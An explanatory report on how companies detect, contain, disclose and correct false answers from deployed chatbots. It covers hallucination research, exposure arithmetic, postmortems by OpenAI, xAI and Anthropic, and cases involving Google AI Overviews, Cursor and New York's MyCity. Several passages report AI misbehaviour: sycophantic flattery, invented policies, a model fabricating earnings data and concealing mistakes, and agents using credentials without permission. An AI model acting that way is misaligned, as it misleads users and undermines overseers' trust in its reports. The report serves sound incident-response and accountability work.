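# How organizations respond when a deployed AI model's false answer spreads before it is corrected

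## What happens between a false answer and its correction

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the AI summaries at the top of many search pages, run on large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Some of their statements are false, and researchers call these hallucinations. A confident falsehood is a false statement that a model makes with no sign of doubt. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or near harm, though databases and laws differ on which events count.

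These errors differ from the mistakes of a single bad adviser in their scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, an error seen by only one in a million still reaches 500 people in a week.

### Why a wrong answer sounds like a right one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of building a model. One is pretraining, when the model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model has little to learn from if the date appears only once in the training text. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20%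 of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every sentence in the training text is true. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of it wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues favor stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which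 is 75% for a penalty of 3. OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, concludes in a plain-language summary that some questions will always be unanswerable, but that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain.

The wording of a false answer currently gives readers little help in recognizing that it is false. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five publicly downloadable models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging was a poor way to tell wrong answers from right ones, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have suppressed some hedges that an ordinary user would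 see.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a model that runs on the user's device, the model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### The same error in many private conversations

A chatbot's false answer typically appears to one person, who asked because they did not know. The next person to ask sees no sign of that earlier exchange. By contrast, a newspaper misprint or a false post reaches many readers in the same words, and usually one of them knows better. That reader writes to the editor or replies under the post, and later readers may see the objection next to the error.

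How often that next person gets the same falsehood depends on the question. Models choose their words partly at random, and a Microsoft post on AI incident response warns that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. But some errors are stable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) pooled the work of 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who wrote their own prompts and put hard multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times each. On 28% of the science questions given to the full-size GPT-4.1, every participant who ran the question got a consistent wrong answer. Different people's prompts kept producing the same mistake, although often only two or three people had run a question, and a few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys.

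Models from different companies also make some of the same errors, which weakens the check of asking a second chatbot. In one dataset of *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed on their errors more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark on Colombian law, agreement on the wrong option was 87% among the models that failed a question. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that benchmark, below the best single model's 90.5%.

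All three results come from multiple-choice tests, which offer only a few wrong answers. Open questions allow many more, so models can make different errors. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for (one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain), and each made up a different answer. A user who had asked any two of them would have seen that the answers conflicted. Asking a second chatbot seems to be a better way to catch made-up details than misconceptions that the models share.

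### The parties and the stages

A false answer can involve four parties. The developer builds the model (EU law says "provider"). The deployer uses it in its own service or work, and may be the same company as the developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user asks the question, and the subject is anyone the false answer is about. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). Holmen found out because he was both the user and the subject. People who are only the subject may never learn of a false answer, or may learn of it from strangers. After the assassination of the US activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, chatbots named an innocent person as the shooter, according to press reports collected in the OECD's entry *AI Chatbots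 Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination*.

An invented case shows the stages in order. A bank runs a help chatbot on a model that it licenses from a developer.

1. **First false answer.** The chatbot tells a customer that the deadline for disputing a card charge is 90 days. The real limit is 60.
2. **Exposure.** Other customers ask and get the same answer. Each person who receives it counts as one exposure.
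3. **Reliance.** Some of them act on it by putting the dispute off, or they pass the figure on to a relative.
4. **Detection.** Someone at the bank learns of the error, perhaps from a complaint or from software that scans the chatbot's answers.
5. **Containment.** The bank stops the chatbot from giving the answer again.
6. **Disclosure.** The bank tells somebody outside: the affected customers, a regulator, the public.
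7. **Remediation.** The bank reopens the disputes of customers who missed the real deadline because of the chatbot.

In real cases, these stages overlap more than this. Reliance can come long after containment. For example, a customer who read "90 days" may not act on it until day 75, two months after the chatbot began giving the right answer.

Company procedures for such events come mostly from cybersecurity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from a project of the standards body OASIS, covers preparation, detection, containment, recovery and a later review. It includes disclosure to affected users in the response. The recovery steps in its summary all repair the system, for example by retraining models, cleaning data and replacing security keys, and none helps a customer who missed a deadline because of a false answer. Google's Trust & Safety team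 uses a classification that fits false answers better. *Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's slides on the team's crisis work, counts hallucinations as "AI incidents", separate from cybersecurity incidents such as break-ins and malware.

### How exposures add up

Suppose, still in the invented case, that the chatbot gives 100 wrong answers an hour, each to a different customer. The bank takes 48 hours to detect the error and another 6 to contain it. The number of exposures is the hourly rate times the total delay:

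100 × (48 + 6) = 5,400

Most of this total builds up before the bank detects the error. Detecting the error twice as fast would cut the total to 3,000, while containing it twice as fast would cut it only to 5,100. If containment is partial, such as a filter that catches half of the questions, 50 wrong answers an hour, or 1,200 a day, still get through for as long as the filter is the only fix.

A two-day delay is plausible. According to Microsoft's post, gaps in safety filters can yield thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first one, and firms without suitable monitoring may first hear of a problem from social media or customer complaints. The example's least realistic assumption is its constant rate. After a shooting or an election, many people ask at once, so most of the exposures may occur before anyone checks the answer.

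### Ways to stop the answer

Containment can act at several places between the question and the model, and the places differ in speed and breadth.

| Measure | What changes | Speed | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a query | A filter withholds AI answers to listed questions | Often within hours | The listed wordings; a rephrased question may get through |
| Editing the system prompt | The deployer's standing instructions to the model, which come before anything a user types | Hours | Every conversation in that service, though the model may not always comply |
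| Fixing a retrieved source | A document or web page that the system looks up before answering | As soon as the system reads the new version | Every question that draws on the source; none that the model answers from its training |
| Rollback | The whole model or software update, in favor of the earlier version | About a day in OpenAI's 2025 case | Everything the update brought in, good and bad; no use if the earlier version made the same error |
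| Retraining | The model itself | Slowest, since the developer must train, test and release it | Potentially every wording, in every service that adopts the new model |

Blocking AI answers to specific queries can leave the same errors in answers to similar ones. In January 2026, after the Guardian reported misleading summaries about liver tests, Google removed its AI Overviews (the summaries above the search results) for the flagged queries, such as "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Android Authority, citing the British Liver Trust, noted that the query "lft reference range" still brought up the same incorrect summaries. Storyboard18 reported that checks some hours later found no Overviews for any of the variants tested, but Google still let users ask the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search.

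The best-documented timings are for a fault in tone rather than a false answer. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff edited the system prompt late that night. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. A rollback was possible because the fault had arrived with an update, but it would not correct a false date that every earlier version also gives.

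Retrieval can hide an error without removing it from the model. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recounts that when noyb, a European digital rights group, complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct such data. In Holmen's case, ChatGPT stopped repeating the false story once it began searching the web. Dawn (2025) reported that noyb maintains the false information remains in the system. If so, ChatGPT might repeat it when answering without a search.

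Microsoft combines these measures in three steps: filters and blocks within the first hour, broader filters and blocks over the next 24 hours, and changes to classifiers or models after that. It advises monitoring the system after each step, because passing one test proves little when a system's answers vary. Outsiders rarely see this work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted the responses that news articles reported for thousands of AI incidents, including withdrawn features, compensation and denial. They caution that companies keep most engineering fixes internal, and that a news report of a response doesn't prove that the response worked or even happened.

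Every measure in the table affects only future answers. The bank's customers still have "90 days" in their chat history, in a screenshot or in memory, and nothing prompts the repaired chatbot to correct it unless they ask again.

### Who hears the correction

Two easily confused measures help in judging whether a correction reaches the people who received the falsehood. Correction reach is the share of those people who later received the correction. The audience ratio is the correction's total audience divided by the falsehood's, whether or not they are the same people.

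Suppose the bank publishes a correction, newspapers pick it up, and 270,000 people read it. With 5,400 exposed customers, the audience ratio is 50, but correction reach is zero if none of those readers had ever asked the chatbot about disputes. Now suppose the bank instead sends a message to the 5,400 accounts and 4,050 customers open it. The audience ratio is only 0.75, but correction reach is 75%. A large audience therefore doesn't guarantee high reach, although a small one does limit it, since a correction that 540 people see can inform at most a tenth of the 5,400.

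The audience ratio is also easier to obtain than correction reach, because it needs only page views and circulation figures. Measuring correction reach requires a record of who received the false answer, as does messaging those people directly. Microsoft points out that AI services often protect privacy by keeping few logs, deleting them early and removing identities, which leaves less evidence of what any user saw. A company that wants to warn people later has to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against keeping these records.

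Even if a correction reached everyone who saw the false answer, some harm would still need to be remedied. A customer who learns on day 75 that the limit was 60 days is too late unless the bank reopens the dispute. Someone in Holmen's position needs the correction to reach the people who read the story about him, but has no way to find out who they are.

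## What companies disclose in postmortems

Only the company that runs a chatbot can see all of its conversations, so outsiders often depend on the company's account of how a fault began and how far it spread. Engineers call such an account a postmortem, and it covers what failed, why nobody caught it sooner and what will change.

Software companies wrote postmortems about outages long before they had chatbots, and these postmortems give precise times. According to OpenAI (2026), conversations on paid ChatGPT plans failed more often than usual from 8:03 to 9:48 a.m. Pacific time on February 10, 2026, because demand had outgrown one group of servers. The company listed five steps that restored service and three planned improvements. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) is nearly as exact. It attributes trouble on January 21, from about 14:00 to 15:26 UTC, to a shortage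 of computing capacity. The company posted this explanation about half an hour later, at 15:58.

Neither write-up gives the number of users who had problems or the share of requests that failed. But the times of an outage are easy to give, because software can automatically log the error that each failed request produces. A false answer produces no error, so staff have to work out later when the false answers began and who received them. Once an outage ends, most users need only a working service, but someone who received a false answer may still believe it.

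A full postmortem of false answers would state when the fault began, who detected it, how many people received the answers, what caused the fault, how the company fixed it, and what it told the recipients. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly explained the causes and fixes of bad answers well, but they have given little information about how many people received them, and none of their accounts describes individual messages to recipients. Most of these accounts concern tone, hate speech or general quality, so they are only indirect evidence of how companies handle factual errors.

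### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI's May 2025 account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users explains in unusual detail how a company came to release a faulty model. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and staff spotted the problem over the weekend from usage and feedback. On Sunday night the company edited the system prompt, which should have softened the model's behavior, and on Monday it began a rollback that took a day. Many users had the faulty version for about four days, including the rollback.

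The problem was the model's excessive agreeableness more than its factual accuracy. An overly agreeable model will sometimes endorse a user's false belief, but OpenAI gave no examples or counts of false statements. The case is relevant to confident falsehoods mainly because a less accurate model would have to pass the same review process.

OpenAI suspects the cause was how it scored the model's answers during training. The model writes many answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened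 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more flattering.

Before launch, the new version did well in automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on signs that users liked the answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Ratings have a similar weakness with confident falsehoods, because a user who doesn't know the right answer has no reason to press thumbs-down.

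Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, called OpenAI's first post on the rollback "relatively thin" but compared this longer one to a good outage postmortem, though it contains no count of users or conversations. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update, which it had expected to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail, so users who noticed ChatGPT's new enthusiasm had little way of knowing that an update had caused it.

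OpenAI admitted that it had tested its models for hallucination and deception but had used the results mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measure or testers' impressions.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept that promise. It does publish hallucination rates. For GPT-5, released later in 2025, it reported that on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on, 11.6% of the main model's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o and 4.8% for the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering. These rates show progress on accuracy, but they don't show whether OpenAI had set a limit beforehand or would have delayed the launch if the model had exceeded it. In October 2025,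 OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (a system card is a public report on a model's safety tests) introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot. These tests are closer to the original fault but have little to do with factual accuracy.

### How the faults came to light

Of these accounts, Google's from May 2024 comes closest to a postmortem of confident falsehoods. Google had just brought AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and people were sharing absurd ones on social media. Google explained in *AI Overviews* (2024), a post on its blog, that the answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" came from a satirical article republished by a geology software company. Almost nobody had asked that question before, and few serious pages discussed it. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum. Google argued that Overviews generally don't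 invent things as other chatbots do, but can misread a question or a source. The company made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on advice from user-written pages.

Google also reported many faked screenshots, some showing dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars. It urged people who saw such images to run the search themselves. This is a weak check, because once Google has changed its system, a new search can't show what an Overview said the week before. Verifying that would require a record of past answers.

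Public replies are easier for outsiders to check. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of X in public threads, and users spotted the problem in two of its three main failures of 2025. The February failure came from a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read the prompt and found the line themselves (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, replied that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that staff had removed it as soon as people pointed it out.

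On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Some of its claims about hate crimes against white South Africans were false, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company withheld the wording of the change and the name of the employee who made it. When Grok later cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed by Hitler, xAI blamed the same change, which suggests that the company's first statement described only part of the effect.

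Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that the replies stopped within a few hours, that someone deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained anything. Deleting the replies protected later readers, but it also removed the one place where people who had already read the false claim could have found a correction next to it.

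By xAI's account, a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought back a set of old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Grok went on to praise Hitler. xAI's statement, in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), is the most exact of the three. xAI reported that its own staff saw bad replies on the morning of July 8 and tested which instructions were responsible, and it quoted those instructions in full. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. Staff could have switched Grok off before they knew the cause, and an earlier pause would have prevented some of the exposures.

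After the May failure, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The February case supports this practice, since users could read the prompt and caught the bad line. Readers of the published prompt might not have noticed the July fault, because it came from code that brought old instructions back.

In August 2025, Claude users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic took weeks to explain the faults. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, McAllister (2025) traced them to three overlapping bugs. One sent some requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. A second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes dropped the most likely word from the candidates when the model was picking its next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August,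 when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

The first bug dates from August 5. Anthropic did not open an incident until early September, according to *Model output quality* (2025), the log on its status page. In the postmortem, as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025), the company gives two reasons for missing the problem. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so test scores barely moved, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. Complaints also jumped on August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, but staff did not immediately connect the two.

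Half a year after Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, its tests again missed a problem. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes that made answers worse, mainly in Claude Code, its programming tool. On March 4, the company reduced how long the model thinks by default. On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected any session left idle for an hour. From then on, the bug kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in that session, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. On April 16, the company added a system prompt line asking for final answers of at most 100 words unless a task needed more. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing failed to catch the bug, and neither the company's tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the complaints at first. Anthropic credited users who had sent feedback or posted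 reproducible examples.

### How many people received the bad answers

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem is the only one of these accounts that includes an estimate of how many users a fault affected. The misrouting bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The share rose after the August 29 change and reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31, a figure also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

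Before the postmortem came out, Anthropic's status page described the same bug as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a person who sends many messages has many chances to meet a rare fault. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouting:

1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

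In practice, the fault was spread less evenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore met the fault repeatedly, while others never did. A misrouted message also did not necessarily receive a wrong answer. Still, the example shows that a low share of affected requests does not necessarily mean a low share of affected users.

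Google's 2024 figure is harder to use. Google found violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that had produced an Overview. Those violations involve harmful or obscene material, so a false answer could go uncounted. Because the rate is per unique query, a bad answer to a popular question would apparently count no more than one to a question that a single person asked.

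OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows that the company can count how often its models use a particular word. It investigates a harmless quirk, the models' growing habit of mentioning goblins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which led staff to a reward signal that favored creature words. A falsehood with distinctive wording, such as a wrong phone number, should be about as easy to count if the logs still exist. A falsehood that the model phrases differently each time would be harder to count, because staff would need software that recognizes the claim in any wording.

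Companies can also reach users inside their products. When people complained about Claude Code's shorter thinking time, Anthropic added startup notices telling them they could change the setting. Such notices could also carry a correction. Anthropic instead reset usage limits for all subscribers on April 23, whether or not the faults had affected them. The reset was fitting compensation for people whose allowance had drained too fast, but it did not identify faulty code that Claude had already written for them.

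| Company and date of fault | Start | First noticed by | Exposure figure | Cause given | Fix | What users got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | No date | Social media users | Policy violations only | Odd questions, satire, forum jokes, misread pages | More than a dozen technical changes | Blog post |
| xAI, February 2025 | No time reported | X users | None | Employee's prompt edit | Edit removed | Posts on X |
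| OpenAI, April 2025 | April 24 | Staff, from usage and feedback | None | Combined reward signals (suspected) | Prompt edit, then rollback | Blog posts |
| xAI, May 2025 | About 3:15 a.m., May 14 | X users | None | "Unauthorized modification" | Details withheld; new checks on prompt edits | Post on X |
| xAI, July 2025 | About 11 p.m., July 7 | xAI staff, by its own account | None | Old instructions returned | Chatbot paused, old code removed | Public apology |
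| Anthropic, August 2025 | August 5 | Users | About 30% of Claude Code users, for one bug | Three infrastructure bugs | New routing, rollbacks | Status updates and postmortem |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | March 4 | Users | None | Three product changes | Two reversals and a bug fix | Postmortem and reset usage limits |

### Why companies leave things out

Companies may leave details out of postmortems because they fear liability. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent. A postmortem that includes the date of a false answer, the number of people who received it and its cause could help a claimant in court. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because none of the companies above gives liability as its reason for leaving something out.

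Uncertainty about the cause is better documented. OpenAI presented its explanation of the GPT-4o fault as provisional. In 2025 Anthropic reversed a suspect change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the bug in that model. In 2026 it took more than a week to find and confirm the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. A company that publishes at once may have to correct its account later, but waiting leaves users without a warning. Companies often avoid this choice by reporting outages in stages. Anthropic did the same for its 2025 quality faults, posting several status updates before the full postmortem.

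Security is the third reason, and OpenAI's rules allow for it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (OpenAI, September 2026) sets out how the company will disclose cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI will take up to six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure and up to 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases will take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details. The company may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common disclosure standard.

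OpenAI faced outside pressure just before it set these rules. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) says that researchers published a report on roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant wiki for German software developers, where OpenAI's AI agents had been writing. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a disclosure framework. When it released the framework, it conceded that its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026).

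These rules may not cover an ordinary hallucination. The six incidents OpenAI released with them all come from training and testing. Two involved made-up data. In one, a model fabricated earnings figures it had failed to find, and in the other, models aimed to invent missing historical data and conceal mistakes. A chatbot that gets a deadline wrong isn't clearly acting against anyone's intentions in that sense. Even if the rules applied, six business days would be a long wait for someone about to act on the answer.

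Part of the case for fuller disclosure is that outsiders can use it. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem was detailed enough for Mike Hearn, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News, to point out an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code. He criticized the company for planning to rely even more on broad evaluations of the model. His criticism seems fair given what Anthropic's evaluations missed in 2026. Published promises, such as OpenAI's about hallucinations, also let outsiders hold a company to its word.

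In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, written as xAI was explaining the South Africa replies, DiResta asks companies to do more than publish postmortems. She wants them to disclose when they have manually adjusted a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive, and to keep audit trails of what their models tell people. She was wary of xAI's plan to publish its prompts, which she thought might be "transparency theater". Of her proposals, audit trails would do the most for people who received a false answer, since they could provide the records needed to contact them, but keeping those records would reduce the privacy that Anthropic's rules exist to protect.

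Businesses that use someone else's model may explain even less, because many of their errors reach only one customer at a time. After a customer service bot at the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap misinformed a customer, a spokesperson told CX Foundation (2026) that the company had found and addressed the root cause and was still deciding what role AI should play in customer support. The site compares the bot's error with an April 2026 incident in which Facebook's AI support agent gave a customer an invented ticket number.

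## False answers to the public and how they were withdrawn

When a company publishes no postmortem, outsiders must reconstruct the timeline from news reports, customers' posts and accounts from people the error harmed. These sources usually show when the public learned of a false answer and what changed afterward, but rarely how many people had already received it. Six cases from 2024 to 2026 have enough public documentation to trace the error from the first people known to have noticed it to the fix, if there was one.

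### Liver blood tests in Google's AI Overviews

Google seemed to act quickly when it removed its AI summaries about liver tests in January 2026. The Guardian's findings about health errors in AI Overviews were public by January 2, the date of the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026). By January 11, the newspaper had reported that the summaries for two searches were gone.

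The British Liver Trust (2026) says it noticed in early 2025 that Google gave misleading information to people who typed "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". That May, a group of charities included the same search in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, alongside complaints from ten other organizations. The forum, a membership body for people who write health information, presented the document to Google in July 2025, according to its *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. Google had the example for about six months before it removed the summary, which it did within nine days of the press coverage. The timing suggests that the coverage influenced Google more than the charities' complaint did, though Google has not explained why it made the change.

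The summary misled people mostly by what it left out. A liver function test is a group of blood tests, and the normal range for each depends on sex, age and ethnicity. The charity objected that the first range in the summary was right only for adult men. Three of the sources were American and one was Indian, so a figure could differ from the British norm by up to a factor of ten. The summary also did not warn that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader could decide to skip a follow-up appointment. Readers could also wrongly conclude that they were ill, since 20% of people with results outside the range have a healthy liver.

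In The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, a Google spokesperson defended the feature, saying that the company's own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that good websites supported it. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* gives the fullest version of this defense. Google argued that many of the Guardian's examples were partial, which made it hard to judge the whole answer. Google also stood by a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, because the summary cited reputable sources and the right diet depends on the patient. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called the same summary "completely incorrect". Many of these patients need fatty food to keep their weight up, and they may not be well enough for treatment if they lose weight.

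Google's complaint about partial examples is reasonable, since outsiders have no record of past Overviews. The complaint is weaker for the liver tests, because Google had known the exact search since July. Calling the information "not inaccurate" also doesn't answer the charity's main objection, because a range can match its source and still reassure someone who should not be reassured.

The removal at first missed rewordings such as "lft reference range", but the ones the press named seem to have stopped producing summaries within hours. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* found that the two original searches still produced no summaries on the Tuesday, two days after the Guardian's report. Other rewordings are harder to check.

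Google may have changed other summaries without removing them. The Guardian had found an Overview that presented the Pap test as a check for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. The Tom's Guide reporter still got an Overview for vaginal cancer symptoms, but it now made that distinction. Google may have corrected the summary, or the answer may have changed by chance, since the charities had found it almost impossible to get the same answer twice, even with identical wording.

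Google does not comment on individual removals, so the Guardian announced this one. When TechCrunch repeated some of the searches, the top result was sometimes the Guardian's own article about the removal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls AI summaries for liver test queries amid accuracy concerns*. Anyone who repeated the search that week therefore had a fair chance of learning that the earlier answer had been unreliable, but someone who had searched once in October, felt reassured and stopped looking had almost no chance of finding out.

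Charities did much of the warning. In a Patient Information Forum survey of its members, more than two in ten had advised the people they serve about likely errors in AI health information, and nearly one in ten had evidence that misinformation from Overviews had affected someone. The MS Society also got an Overview corrected after finding by chance that it treated two separate forms of multiple sclerosis, primary progressive and secondary progressive, as if one followed the other. The charity published a web page answering that specific question, and the summary was then right. In their document, the charities describe this way of working as unsustainable for organizations already short of money.

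In November 2026 Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, signed an open letter asking the UK government for safety standards for AI health information. Its communications director, Vanessa Hebditch, had welcomed the January removal as "excellent news", but she now complained that there were still no consistent safeguards.

### Cursor's invented login rule

The quickest public correction of the six came from Anysphere, a small company that makes the programming tool Cursor. In April 2025, some Cursor customers found that switching computers logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from a bot named "Sam". According to the email, which eWeek quotes, Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

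There was no such rule, but the answer was easy to believe because it explained something customers could see on their own screens. The real cause was a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two events finish. On slow connections it created unwanted login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. A customer who tested the supposed rule by logging in on a second machine might well have concluded that it was real.

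The email went to one person, but the story reached Reddit, where other customers said they were canceling. Cursor replied in the Reddit thread about three hours later, after the story had spread, according to CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out*. Michael Truell, a cofounder, wrote that the company had no such policy, blamed a "front-line AI support bot" and apologized.

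Replying in the thread was a good choice because many of its readers had just seen the false rule. The reply did less for customers who had canceled and moved on, or who had heard the story elsewhere. Someone also deleted the original post, so people who went back later might not have found the false rule and the reply together.

Anysphere fixed the login bug. Particle's *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* adds that the company began labeling AI-written support replies and announced refunds for affected users. The summary doesn't say how many there were, so "affected users" could mean the customer who got the email or everyone who canceled because of it. The label is useful because customers had taken "Sam" for a person. The bot could still invent another policy, but customers who know a machine wrote the reply may be more likely to question it.

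The damage in Cursor's case was unusually easy to reverse, because Cursor could refund a subscription and the customer could sign up again. Fortune compares the case with Air Canada's, in which a chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist and a customer had already paid for flights.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in 2023 to help small business owners understand city rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was part of the city's larger MyCity digital project. On March 29, 2024, two news organizations published the results of their tests of the chatbot. It had said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal. It had also advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to VICE.

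Futurism's *Fight City Hall* notes that the bot correctly explained employers' duty to report tips for tax and payroll but was wrong about who may keep them. A mix of right and wrong answers is risky for a shop owner, who might test the bot on a rule they already know, get a good answer and then trust it on one they don't.

New York City kept its AI chatbot on the city's official website after an exposé of its false answers, as Offenhartz (2024) described in *New York City's AI chatbot*. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged problems but argued that the tool needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). By April 2, four days after the exposé, the site was advising visitors to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice". Readers had meanwhile asked the chatbot their own questions about work and housing, and THE CITY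 (2024), which had tested it with The Markup, reported that it was still encouraging illegal behavior.

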